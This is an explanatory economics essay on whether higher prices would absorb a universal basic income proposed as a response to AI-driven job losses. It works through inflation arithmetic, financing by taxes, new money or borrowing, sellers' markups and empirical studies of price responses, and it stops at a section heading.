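# Would Higher Prices Cancel Out a Universal Basic Income Meant to Offset AI Job Loss?

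## The claim that prices would cancel out a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every resident of a country, with no work requirement or income test. The English radical Thomas Spence proposed one in 1797, funded by land rents, and in 1968 about 1,200 economists signed a call for a guaranteed income for every American. Artificial intelligence has brought the idea back into politics, with supporters arguing that a UBI would protect people who lose their jobs to AI. Critics often reply that businesses and landlords would raise their prices once households had more to spend, leaving recipients about where they started.

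Some payments resemble a UBI without being one. A guaranteed minimum income goes only to people whose other income falls below a set level. A one-off payment to everybody is universal, but people can't plan around it. Taiwan sent every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, and legislators have proposed another NT$10,000. Prochazka (2026) describes these payments in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, an association that promotes basic income. The sponsors of the latest bill present the money as compensation for inflation, whereas the main worry in the American debate is that such payments would cause inflation.

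The case for a UBI as an answer to AI rests on the premise that AI, which automates knowledge work as well as repetitive tasks, could eliminate jobs several times faster than it creates them. Retraining would then be futile because the replacement jobs would not exist. Jean (2026), chief economist at the Canadian financial group Desjardins, describes this premise in *Universal Basic Income* but doubts it. Some AI executives have concluded that a UBI is needed, and Google helped fund pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that gave participants roughly $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). National proposals usually offer $1,000 a month. Andrew Yang campaigned on that amount for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would tax AI to give it to everyone, according to Reason's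 *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026).

### Three strengths of the objection

The strongest form of the objection is that higher prices would absorb the whole payment. *Can UBI overcome inflation and rent seeking*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lays out the reasoning. A UBI gives people more money, the extra money uses up the available supply of the goods they want, and after a few good months everything costs more, until the UBI is merely "the cost of being broke". The post compares this to a person who has a monthly income but is still homeless because the income doesn't cover the cheapest housing available. Rent may behave quite differently from the price of bread or phones, so the comparison supports a claim about housing better than a claim about all prices.

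A weaker version of the claim holds that higher prices would take part of the payment, and some UBI supporters accept this. In *17 Key Variables That Determine UBI's Inflationary Impact*, the campaigner Scott Santens writes that a UBI can certainly be inflationary if a government does it in a certain way and in a certain context. His first variable is size. Payments of $100 a month and $10,000 a month would have different effects, because larger payments add more demand and may lead more people to work less, which shrinks supply. Once both sides accept that prices could take some of the money, the disagreement is about how much.

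The narrowest version of the claim is that prices would rise only in particular markets, above all housing. Landlords of low-rent homes would know that their tenants could pay more, and new housing takes time to build. A tenant in a crowded city could then lose much of the payment to higher rent, while a homeowner in a small town lost almost none of it. A Fox News opinion piece makes both this claim and broader ones. It argues that printing money to pay for a UBI would fuel inflation, "a hidden tax on working families", and that the intended beneficiaries could suffer most in housing and health care.

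A reply in the same LessWrong thread points out that how the government pays for a basic income matters to all three versions, because taxes reduce spending elsewhere and new money does not.

### Who makes the argument now

The clearest recent example in national politics is *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Bandoch and Corinth, 2026), published in National Review on November 18, 2026, two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress. Joshua Bandoch of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and Kevin Corinth of the American Enterprise Institute urge the new majority to reject a UBI. Voters had ranked the economy and affordability as their top issues, about 15 percentage points ahead of health care, so they expect Congress to look for policies it can advertise as relief from the cost of living. They argue that a UBI "would backfire by reigniting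 inflation and ultimately harming those it attempts to help".

The inflation argument is based on the size of the programme. Nationwide payments could cost trillions of dollars a year, and spending on that scale risks a new round of price rises. Bandoch and Corinth describe this inflation as a risk in their summary but as a certainty in their opening paragraphs. They also claim that recipients would end up worse off, which does not follow from inflation alone, because a payment can raise prices and still leave the people who receive it better off.

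Two months earlier, in September 2026, President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult if Republicans kept Congress, and his proposal met the same objection. Paying 270 million adults would have cost more than $1.3 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Trump wants to send Americans money* (Barrow, Mascaro and Boak, 2026). Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, objected to the attempt to buy his vote and added, "Not to mention the inflation this would cause." Economists who spoke to CBS took a similar view (CBS News, *Trump's $5,000 dividend would reignite inflation and swell the U.S. deficit*, 2026). The objection therefore applies to any large payment to nearly everyone, including UBI, and is not confined to one party. Elon Musk, who wants a federally funded "universal high income", answers it by predicting that AI will produce goods fast enough to prevent inflation.

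### From extra money to higher prices

The price level is the average price of what households buy, and inflation is the rate at which that average rises. If a basket of groceries goes from $100 to $103 and stays there, the price level has risen 3%, but inflation is back at zero a year later. A UBI could cause a one-time increase like this without making prices climb year after year.

The real value of a sum of money is what it buys after allowing for price changes. American hourly wages rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). An hour's pay therefore bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier.

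If every adult in a town began to receive $1,000 a month, the effect on shop prices would depend first on how much of it they spent. Money that went into savings would put no immediate pressure on prices. The share of an extra dollar that a household spends is called its marginal propensity to consume, so a family that spends 60 cents and saves the rest has a propensity of 0.6.

The spending then reaches sellers, who can offer more, charge more, or both. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity on offer when the price rises 1%. If the price of haircuts rises 10% and barbers offer 20% more of them, the elasticity is 2. The elasticity is near zero for flats in a city that has stopped building, so extra demand there leads almost entirely to higher rents.

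Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%. A café that raises its prices 10% and sells 30% fewer coffees faces a demand elasticity of 3. The fewer customers a seller would lose by raising its price, the larger the markup it can keep. Markup is the gap between the price and the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of that cost, so a sandwich that costs $4 to make and sells for $6 has a markup of 50%. People who say that businesses would "just charge more" are predicting higher markups. The LessWrong argument about limited supply involves a different mechanism, which could raise prices even if no seller's markup changed.

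The last factor is slack, meaning workers, shops or machines that could produce more at little extra cost. A restaurant with empty tables, for example, has slack. Economists disagree about how much the United States has now. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or very near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 4.5 million people work part time but would prefer full-time jobs, and another 5.5 million want a job but are not officially counted as unemployed. Heavy job loss to AI would create slack among workers, so a UBI introduced after such losses would start with more people available to hire than one introduced today.

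### Absorbed share and offset

To compare evidence from villages, rents and whole countries, it helps to have a single measure. The absorbed share is the part of a payment's buying power that a recipient loses to the price rises the payment causes:

absorbed share = 1 − (real gain ÷ payment)

Suppose a cleaner who earns $2,000 a month begins to receive an extra $1,000. The payments raise the price of everything she buys by 5%, and her wage stays the same. Her $3,000 now buys what $2,857 bought before, so her real gain is $857 and the absorbed share is about 14%. The share is larger than 5% because higher prices also reduce what her wage can buy. Prices would have to rise by 50% to cancel her payment completely, and any larger rise would leave her worse off than she was without it.

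Higher prices alone would therefore have to absorb more than 100% of a UBI to harm the people it is meant to help. Bandoch and Corinth also cite weaker work incentives and less upward mobility as sources of harm, but those are separate arguments that need their own evidence.

Offset is the share of a lost wage that the payment replaces in real terms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, private-sector pay averaged $38.10 an hour in November 2026 for a 34.4-hour week, which comes to about $5,700 a month before tax. A payment of $1,000 a month would offset about 18% of that wage if prices did not change, and about 14% if higher prices absorbed 20% of the payment. Most of the worker's loss remains in either case, so a low offset is not evidence that higher prices cancelled out the payment.

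### The scale of the problem in late 2026

Mass unemployment from AI has not arrived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% and 7.8 million a year earlier. Part of the latest fall happened because the labor force shrank by 178,000 in a month.

Layoff announcements give a rough idea of how many job losses are due to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November and 692,510 since January, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28% of the November cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The firm counted 142,393 AI-attributed cuts from January to November, up 160% on the year before, and 214,218 since 2023 (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).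 The January to November cuts attributed to AI equal less than one in a thousand of the 163.6 million Americans in work.

These are employers' own explanations for planned cuts. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), from the trade publication Human Resources Director, reported in October that labor data did not support them. Layoff counts can also miss reduced hiring, because a company that stops recruiting graduates makes no announcement. *Debatable* (Bourne, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites early evidence from the AI company Anthropic of slower hiring of younger workers but no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

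The cost of a UBI is large by comparison. Bourne estimates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the federal budget. That figure covers only about 308 million people, which is less than the whole population. An older calculation by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, used 328 million Americans, which would raise the cost to $3.9 trillion. Paying only the 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion. In *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019), the economists Kearney and Mogstad found that $10,000 a year per adult would take more than half of the federal budget at the time.

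All of these are gross figures, which count every check sent out and ignore what comes back in tax. The CBPP estimated that making a $3.28 trillion UBI taxable would cut its cost to between $2.5 trillion and $2.75 trillion. Even so, on Bourne's figures there would be about 45 recipients for each person now unemployed. Most of the new spending power would go to people who have not lost a job, which is one reason to take the objection about prices seriously.

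No country has paid a full UBI, one large enough to cover basic needs, so all the evidence is partial. Pilots can show what recipients do with the money, but giving a few hundred people more cash will not change a city's prices. Researchers instead use price theory, village experiments that tracked prices after cash transfers, and studies of American food prices, Alaskan consumer prices and rents. They also draw on the records of payments to nearly everyone in Iran, Mongolia and the Marshall Islands, the inflation that followed the pandemic payments, and models of an economy in which AI replaces workers.

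## What a general price rise does to a flat payment

The sceptic's argument is strongest in an economy that can't produce anything more. Every worker, shop and machine is already busy, so when the government creates new money and gives everyone the same amount, all of it goes into higher prices. The philosopher David Hume imagined something close to this in *Of Interest* (1752), where every man in Great Britain wakes up with an extra five pounds in his pocket, more than doubling the money in the kingdom. If the country had nothing but landlords and peasants, he wrote, this would only "encrease the prices of every thing, without any farther consequence".

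Hume's conclusion may well hold for interest rates, which he was writing about, but it doesn't hold for what each person can buy. Earlier in the essay, he argued that multiplying a country's gold and silver by fifteen makes no difference, which is right if everybody's money grows fifteenfold. But giving each person five pounds raises a landlord's £100 to £105 and a peasant's £1 to £6. If prices slightly more than double, the landlord can buy about half as much as before and the peasant nearly three times as much.

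### Who gains when all the new money goes into prices

Take a person with income y in a country where the average income is A, and give everybody a payment of b. Total spending rises by the fraction b/A. The quantity of goods hasn't changed, so the price level rises by the same fraction, and the person's income, measured in the old prices, goes from y to

(y + b) ÷ (1 + b/A)

This is more than y only if y + b is more than y + yb/A, which simplifies to y < A. People with below-average incomes gain, people with above-average incomes lose, and people with exactly the average income are unaffected. Because b cancels out, the size of the payment affects how much people gain or lose but not who gains.

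Suppose five people have incomes of $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $130,000, which makes the average $50,000. The government creates $60,000 and gives each of them $12,000. They now have $310,000 to spend on goods that used to cost $250,000, so prices rise 24%. The first person has $12,000, which buys what about $9,700 bought before. In thousands of dollars at the old prices, the results are:

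| Income before | New money, $12,000 each | Absorbed share | 24% income tax, $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 19% | 12.0 |
| 20 | 25.8 | 52% | 27.2 |
| 40 | 41.9 | 84% | 42.4 |
| 60 | 58.1 | 116% | 57.6 |
| 130 | 114.5 | 229% | 110.8 |

The absorbed share simplifies to (y + b) ÷ (A + b), a person's cash income divided by the average cash income, both including the payment. It is 100% for someone on $50,000, so higher prices would cancel out a UBI for the average earner in this economy. A displaced worker with no other income keeps about four-fifths of the payment's buying power, even though every new dollar has gone into prices. Three of the five people gain, including the one in the middle, because one high income pulls the average up. Incomes in most countries are skewed in the same way.

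A bigger payment loses a larger share of its value. At $6,000, the person with no income would lose 11% of it, and at $50,000 prices would double, so they would lose half. Higher prices could never cancel out the whole payment, because some money always buys more than no money. One contributor to the LessWrong thread *Can UBI overcome inflation and rent seeking* made much the same argument, and the sceptic who had started the thread by calling a UBI a nonstarter accepted that it could help people at the bottom. He still suspected that sellers who control something scarce, such as landlords, would find a way to take the money.

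### New money compared with a tax

Output hasn't changed in the example, so the three poorer people can gain only what the other two lose, about $17,400 in total. The new money has worked like a tax on the incomes of the better-off.

An ordinary tax does the same thing more openly. A flat 24% tax on the five incomes raises the same $60,000 and funds the same $12,000 payment to each person without raising prices. The person with no income does better under the tax because a 24% rise in prices cuts what every dollar buys by 19%, including the dollars in the payment.

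Indexing the payment, which means raising it automatically with prices, removes this difference. For the payment to keep buying what $12,000 used to buy, the government has to hand out more dollars, which pushes prices up further and makes still more dollars necessary. The increases stop when prices have risen about 32% and the payment is about $15,800. Everybody's real income is then exactly what it would be under the 24% tax. So anyone who thinks an indexed, money-financed payment does nothing for a person with no income must think the same of a flat tax whose proceeds everyone shares equally.

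*Redistribution and the monetary-fiscal policy mix* (2023), in the journal Quantitative Economics, reaches a similar result with a more formal model. In that model, paying for transfers through inflation has the same effects on output, consumption and household welfare as paying through conventional taxes, and only the path of inflation differs. This equivalence depends on the simplifying assumptions that prices adjust at once and that neither inflation nor taxes change how people behave.

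*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys policies for an economy in which machines can eventually do every valuable task better than people. One is an "unfunded" UBI, with no new tax behind it, that always equals a fixed share u of total disposable income. Disposable income then equals what people earn after tax divided by (1 − u), and the paper describes the effect as a cut in the effective tax rates on capital, labor and AI. If u is 24%, dividing by 0.76 raises incomes by about 32%, the same figure as the price rise in the indexed example. The paper's framework has no price level. When output is fixed, the extra income cannot buy more goods, so the apparent tax cut becomes inflation.

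They compare this case to a consumption tax, and the comparison is also useful for a payment that isn't indexed. A 24% sales tax on everything the five people buy would raise $60,000, enough to pay each of them $12,000, and would increase shop prices by 24%. Real incomes would be the same as if new money had funded the payments. Growiec and colleagues note that a consumption tax proportionally reduces the real value of the UBI itself, for the same reason that inflation does.

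They also write in their paper that an equal payment leaves the variance of incomes unchanged unless the way the government finances it changes the variance, which seems to contradict the example. In dollars, the claim holds for the five people, since the richest still has $130,000 more than the poorest after the payment. But because of inflation, that gap now buys only what about $105,000 used to buy, even though the government has not legislated a tax.

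### Paying it every year

A UBI is paid regularly, which strengthens the sceptic's case. Suppose the government creates another $60,000 in the second year. Incomes have caught up with the first year's prices, so the five people earn $310,000 between them and spend $370,000 once they have the new money. Prices are now 48% above where they began. The $12,000 payment bought about $9,700 worth of goods in the first year, but it buys $8,100 worth in the second, $7,000 in the third and $3,500 in the tenth. Inflation slows from 24% to 19% to 16% and eventually to below 8%, because $60,000 is a shrinking share of total spending. By then the payment causes little inflation because it buys little, as happened in Iran when the government didn't raise its payment in line with prices.

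Economic growth can also shrink a flat payment relative to other incomes, even if prices are steady. Growiec and colleagues warn that a UBI fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggest tying it to total output, disposable income or capital. If AI doubled everyone else's income, a payment that kept up with prices would still buy the same groceries, but it would fall from 24% of the average income to 12%.

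If the payment is indexed to prices, its real value stays at $12,000 a year, but inflation doesn't fade. Prices rise about 32% every year and nearly quadruple in five years. The 24% tax would give the five people the same real incomes each year with stable prices.

In practice 32% is probably too low. The example assumes that incomes catch up with prices once a year, but workers who had lived through a year of 32% inflation would presumably ask for more frequent raises. New money can take something from the better-off only while their incomes lag behind prices. If incomes caught up every quarter, prices would have to rise by 32% each quarter to support the same payment, and they would triple within a year. Prices would have to double each time incomes caught up to support an indexed payment worth half the average income, and no rate of inflation could support one worth the whole average.

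A growing economy needs more money for its transactions, so the government can create some without raising prices, as a reply in the LessWrong thread explains. In the example, 2% growth would cover $1,000 per person per year, one-twelfth of the payment.

### Paying for it with borrowed money

Borrowing can act like a tax or like new money, depending on what the lenders would otherwise have done with their money and on whether anyone pays the debt back. Suppose the person on $130,000 buys $60,000 of government bonds and spends that much less. If the government uses the $60,000 to pay everyone $12,000, total spending and prices don't change. The lender buys fewer goods today in exchange for repayment later, which future taxpayers have to fund. But if the lender would have left the money idle in an account, buying the bonds doesn't reduce their spending, and prices rise as they would with newly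 created money.

The government can also put off repayment by selling new bonds to replace the old ones. Sawyer (2024), in *Macroeconomic Observations on Paying for and Funding Universal Basic Income*, explains when this works. If the government runs the same primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) every year, its debt as a share of GDP settles at that deficit divided by the gap between the growth rate and the interest rate. When growth is two percentage points above interest, a deficit of 3% of GDP leads to a debt of 150% of GDP, and a deficit of 24%, the size of the payment in the example, leads to 1,200%. If the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, the debt keeps rising as a share of GDP.

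Sawyer, an emeritus professor of economics at the University of Leeds, also argues that in any one year the government can run a deficit without overheating the economy only to the extent that, at full capacity, the public wants to save more than firms want to invest. If the government already runs the deficit that gives full employment, it has no room for an additional unfunded payment. Some UBI supporters propose getting around this limit with "sovereign money", which the central bank would issue without any matching debt. Sawyer replies that the same limit applies, because the extra spending is the same whether bonds or new money cover the deficit. The room for a deficit also changes from year to year with private saving and investment, which makes it a poor basis for a payment people are meant to rely on.

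Governments can't always choose between selling bonds and creating money. CORE Econ's *The sky's the limit*, part of a free economics textbook, explains that they have to print money when investors won't buy enough bonds, for example because they fear a default. A UBI funded at first by borrowing could therefore end up being funded by new money.

In *Price Level and Inflation Dynamics in Heterogeneous Agent Economies*, Kaplan, Nikolakoudis and Violante (2023) modelled the American economy with fixed output and prices that can move freely. The government issues new debt equal to 16% of what it already owes, gives the proceeds to households in equal shares and never raises taxes to pay it off. They first treated the whole country as a single household, and the price level rose just enough to cancel the new debt while nothing else changed, as the sceptic predicts. This version of the model can't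 show some people gaining at others' expense, because its only household has the average income and savings.

With realistic differences in income and savings, prices jumped by more, about 21%, but the 55% of households with less than $51,400 in assets came out ahead. In a 2023 research brief on the paper, the Becker Friedman Institute (BFI) explains both results with a $1,000 check. A poor household loses very little to inflation because it has few savings, so it is better off and spends more. A rich household loses more on its savings than the check is worth, so it spends less, but its cut is smaller than the poor household's increase. The extra demand raises prices further. When Kaplan and colleagues sent the money only to the poorer 60% of households, prices jumped 25%.

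In this model, whether someone gains or loses depends more on their savings than on their income. A warehouse worker who lost a job to AI and had $3,000 in the bank would gain, while a laid-off accountant with $200,000 could easily lose, at least from a one-off payment.

The same economists calculated how much the government could permanently raise everyone's transfers without raising taxes. Their model economy starts with a primary deficit of 3.3% of GDP, which could rise to 4.6% at most before households would no longer hold the government's debt at any positive value. That allows an increase of 1.3% of GDP, whereas paying every American $1,000 a month would cost more than 10%, based on Bourne's estimate of $3.7 trillion. The model gives little support to the idea that prices would cancel out a payment for poor households, but it supports fairly well the claim that a country can't fund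 a full UBI by borrowing.

Prices can also rise when taxes fund the payments. Kaplan and colleagues simulated a one-time tax on the wealth of the richest 10%, with the proceeds going to the poorest 60%. Prices rose for a while, even though the government borrowed nothing extra, because the poor spent more of the money than the rich would have.

### When output and incomes can change

The arithmetic for the five people assumes that output is fixed, that all prices rise once, and that incomes don't change until the following year. Each assumption could be wrong in either direction.

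Assuming fixed output is too pessimistic when the economy has slack. Even Hume allowed that new money might raise output "by exciting industry" while prices were still adjusting. If output in the example rose 5%, prices would rise 18% instead of 24%, the person with no income would have about $10,200 at the old prices, and the average earner would gain $2,500. Elon Musk predicts that AI will raise output enough to prevent the inflation entirely. Output would then have to grow 24% in the first year, and by the same number of dollars every year afterwards for as long as the payments continued.

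Output could also fall, if people used the payment to work less. Under Sawyer's two assumptions about this, raising a basic income from 10% to 30% of income per head shrinks the labor force by about 3% or 9%. He says there is little evidence to choose between them. If output fell by those amounts in the example, prices would rise 28% or 36%, and the payment would be worth about $9,400 or $8,800 to someone with no other income. The average earner would now lose $1,500 or $4,500. Falling output would raise prices more if the payment were indexed, with a 9% fall increasing the required price rise from 32% to 49%. When Kaplan and colleagues let people in their model choose their hours, permanently higher deficits also reduced work and output, which led to a larger rise in prices.

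Prices don't all move together, and the ones that matter to a displaced worker are for things people with little money buy. If those prices doubled, the first person, who has no other income, would still keep half of the payment's value. For the person on $20,000, a 60% rise would wipe out the gain. One reply in the LessWrong thread suggests smaller increases, because rich and poor people buy many of the same things and the resources used to make goods for the poor can usually make goods for the rich too. A shift in spending from one group to the other would then mostly change what gets produced. This argument is less convincing for housing in cities where builders can't add much.

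The assumption about incomes may be the most generous to a UBI. Another participant in the thread pointed out that inflation takes a smaller share of a rich person's wealth, because less of it is in cash. The same can be true of income, and a government can't choose whose income keeps up with inflation the way it can choose to tax profits. Suppose the person on $130,000 owns businesses whose profits rise in step with prices, while the other four live on wages fixed for the year. The whole burden then falls on the wage earners, and prices have to rise 50% for the totals to balance. The person with no income still gains $8,000, an absorbed share of 33%. The person on $20,000 gains only about $1,300, the person on $40,000 loses $5,300, and the business owner gains $8,000.

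## How sellers set prices when customers have more money

The business owner in the last example gained $8,000 because profits rose in step with prices. Real businesses set their prices separately, and a shop that could make more money by charging more already has a reason to do so without a UBI. The payment will therefore raise a shop's prices only if it raises the shop's costs or changes the price at which the shop earns the most.

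### Many sellers competing for the same customers

In a competitive market, such as eggs, no seller can charge more than the going rate. The price settles where the quantity people want to buy equals the quantity sellers offer. A UBI's effect on that price depends partly on income elasticity, which is the percentage by which people buy more of something when their income rises 1%. It is low for salt and higher for restaurant meals.

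Suppose incomes rise by m percent and the price then rises by p percent. Buyers want more because they have more money (income elasticity × m) and less because the price is higher (demand elasticity × p). Sellers offer more because of the higher price (supply elasticity × p). Setting the change in purchases equal to the change in supply and solving for p gives

price rise = (income elasticity × income rise) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

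If incomes rise 6%, the income elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, the result depends on how easily sellers can expand:

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Extra quantity sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.7% |

The formula uses the income of the people who buy the product. A payment of $1,000 a month raises the income of the cleaner on $2,000 by 50% but that of a manager on $10,000 by only 10%, so a UBI would add more to demand for the things poorer people buy. If taxes fund it, better-off people have less to spend, and the formula gives lower prices for the things they buy. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so a 50% increase in income would need a more careful calculation.

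Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, draw a diagram in which a village shop's supply curve slopes upward, so a cash payment that shifts the demand curve to the right raises the price. They explain that the supply curve can slope upward even when the shop only resells packaged food from elsewhere, because a shopkeeper in a remote village who runs out of stock might have to travel to the next village and buy from a shop there. If a village can bring in as much as it likes at the outside price, the supply curve is flat, and extra demand brings in more goods without raising prices. This is why economists expect a UBI to raise the price of haircuts more than the price of phones.

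### Sellers with market power

Most shops have some freedom to set their own prices, because some customers will stay after a small increase. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers for an item that costs it $10, sells the item for $12.50, and faces a demand elasticity of 5. If it raises the price by one cent, it earns about $10 more from the customers who stay. It also loses four customers, each of whom brought in $2.50 of profit, which costs it $10. The gain and the loss cancel out, so $12.50 is already the best price. In general, the best price is

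cost × demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity − 1)

Now suppose that a UBI doubles the number of customers and the new ones are just like the old ones. Raising the price by a cent would bring in an extra $20 but drive away eight customers who together provide $20 in profit. The best price is therefore still $12.50, and the shop sells twice as much. The shop would charge more if serving more people raised the cost of each sale.

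The result changes if having more money makes customers care less about the price. If the demand elasticity falls from 5 to 4, raising the price by a cent still brings in an extra $10 but loses the shop only about $8 in profit from lost sales. The most profitable price rises 6.7%, to $13.33, and the markup goes from 25% to 33%.

Cunha and colleagues also draw a diagram of this kind of market, with a single seller, a constant cost and a straight-line demand curve. Half of any upward shift in the demand curve goes into the price. If the cost is $10 and the most anybody would pay is $20, the most profitable price is $15, halfway between them. If a payment makes every customer willing to pay $2 more, that price rises to $16. The price rises here, unlike when the number of customers doubles, because each customer values the item more and fewer of them leave when the price goes up. At the old price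 of $15, the demand elasticity has fallen from 3 to about 2.1.

Competition weakens this effect. Cunha and colleagues use the Cournot model, in which each seller decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. With N sellers, 1/(N + 1) of the upward shift goes into the price. For the same $2 shift:

| Number of sellers | Price before | Price after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $16.00 | 6.7% |
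| 4 | $12.00 | $12.40 | 3.3% |
| 9 | $11.00 | $11.20 | 1.8% |

Prices in this model don't change if the payment multiplies demand at every price by the same factor, as doubling the number of customers would. With some other demand curves, higher demand can even lower prices in a market with few sellers. So we can't determine from theory alone whether a UBI would lead shops with market power to charge more. That depends mostly on how much less people compare prices when they have more money.

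### Higher costs and higher demand

If a UBI gives customers more money and the cost of making bread hasn't changed, the old price is still profitable, and a baker who keeps it can win customers from one who raises it. Shoppers may expect prices to rise anyway because they have often seen businesses pass on higher costs. A rise in the cost of wheat is different because it affects every baker, so none of them can keep the old price without giving up profit.

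In a competitive market, the share of a cost increase that reaches the price is the supply elasticity divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, sellers pass on 75% of a cost increase when the supply elasticity is 1.5, and 95% when it is 10. But an income rise that raises the price by 3% when the supply elasticity is 1.5 raises it by only 0.6% when it is 10. A UBI would therefore raise prices least in the markets where sellers pass on the largest share of cost increases.

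A UBI could still raise sellers' costs. If fewer people were willing to work night shifts, employers would have to pay more for them, and customers would pay most of the difference. Higher wages would affect a barber, whose main cost is labor, far more than they would a supermarket, whose main cost is the goods it buys.

### Whether every seller could take the payment

Even if every seller knew about the payment and tried to raise prices to match, as the boldest version of the objection assumes, they could not all collect the same $1,000. Suppose the cleaner spends her $2,000 wage on rent ($900), food ($400), transport ($300) and everything else ($400). If her landlord, her supermarket, her bus company and all the other businesses as a group each tried to collect the whole payment, she would need an extra $4,000 but would have only $1,000. If the landlord raised her rent by $300, the others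 could take at most $700 between them, which would require raising their prices by 64%.

The cleaner loses the $300 only once, even if the same money is spent again. The landlord might spend it at a restaurant, adding to demand, and the restaurant could then raise its prices. Those higher prices would fall mainly on the people who eat there.

The same limit applies to the formula for a competitive market. With fixed supply, the formula gave a 12% price rise after a 6% income rise. One product's price can rise that much because people can pay for it by cutting back on others, but all prices can't rise that much at once. When all prices rise together, people have nothing cheaper to switch to and can only buy less overall, so the demand elasticity for all goods combined is 1. With fixed supply, prices then rise 6%, which cancels the payment for the average earner, as in the example with five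 people. If the supply elasticity of the whole economy were 1.5, prices would rise 2.4%. This would absorb about 41% of the payment for the average earner and about 12% for someone on a quarter of the average income, provided their other income didn't change.

### What American shops did when customers got richer

*House Prices, Local Demand, and Retail Prices* (Stroebel and Vavra, 2019) studies how shops responded when Americans became wealthier because their homes gained value. It uses records from about 7,200 grocery stores and drugstores between 2001 and 2011. It compares the price of the same item in the same store over time, so that customers switching to more expensive brands would not be mistaken for a price increase. The items, mostly packaged food, drinks, cleaning products and toiletries, made up about 15% of household spending.

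House prices and shop prices could rise together for other reasons, such as a local boom in jobs, so Stroebel and Vavra compared cities where water, steep land or strict rules make it hard to build homes with cities where building is easy. When national demand for housing rose, house prices went up most where building was hard, for reasons that had little to do with shops. They found that a 10% rise in house prices raised shop prices by about 1.5% to 2%.

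They also compared neighborhoods with different shares of homeowners. Higher house prices make owners richer but not renters, who may even end up worse off. Shop prices rose most in neighborhoods where most people owned their homes. In those with the fewest owners, higher house prices had no clear effect on shop prices. Other explanations, such as higher rents for the shops, would probably not depend on how many customers were homeowners.

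Costs didn't explain the increases. Across 250 stores of a large retail chain, markups rose with local house prices, but what the chain paid for each item did not. The markups probably rose because homeowners changed how they shopped. Among households that scanned their purchases at home, homeowners spent more, used fewer coupons and bought fewer sale items and store brands when local house prices rose, while renters hardly changed their shopping.

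This is fairly good evidence that businesses do "just charge more" when their customers have more money, but higher prices accounted for only about 30% of the extra spending, and the rest went to buying more goods. The result might not carry over exactly to a UBI, which would reach renters too and would arrive as monthly income. An earlier study of the same store records found that prices barely responded to local unemployment, but Stroebel and Vavra suggest that unemployment is a poor test because it mixes changes in supply and demand and directly affects few people.

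Nord (2022), in *Shopping, Demand Composition, and Equilibrium Prices*, found that poorer households put more effort into finding low prices, and that shops charge higher markups on products bought mostly by richer people. Sangani (2022) reports in *Markups Across the Income Distribution* that high-income households pay markups 14 percentage points higher than low-income households do, or 7 points higher when both shop at the same store. On an item that costs the shop $10, 14 points is $1.40. A UBI that moved a poor household partway up the income scale would probably raise the markups it pays by only part of this gap, and some of the increase would come from the household choosing more convenient or more expensive shops.

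A tax-financed UBI would also shift spending toward poorer people, who compare prices more, and this should push markups down. *Pricing Inequality* (Mongey and Waugh, 2025) models both this effect and the opposing one, in which people who get more money become less sensitive to prices. In the model, the poorest fifth of households are about three times as sensitive to prices as the richest fifth. The government borrows to give households a one-time payment worth 1% of GDP and repays the debt through higher income taxes later. Poorer households become less sensitive to prices and switch to more expensive products, while richer households save for the coming taxes and become slightly more sensitive. Overall, the average markup rises by 0.3 percentage points and prices rise by 0.4%. In a version of the model where wealth has no effect on price sensitivity, markups don't change.

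If prices stayed 0.4% higher for a year, a household on the average income would lose about 40% of its payment, and a household on a quarter of the average would lose about 10%. Multiplying these results by ten to estimate the effect of a full UBI would be risky, because people would respond differently to a permanent payment with permanent taxes. The model reproduces Stroebel and Vavra's finding about neighborhoods with more homeowners, which is some reason to trust it. Mongey and Waugh also cite a 2024 study by Gupta of an income increase among poorer households in India, in which firms that sold to poorer customers raised their markups and firms that sold to richer ones did not.

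Job losses would have the opposite effect. Mongey and Waugh discuss earlier research in which unemployed people spend more time looking for low prices, so markups fall when unemployment is high. A displaced worker who received $1,000 a month instead of a $5,700 wage would presumably still shop more carefully than before.

### New competitors, new products and national chains

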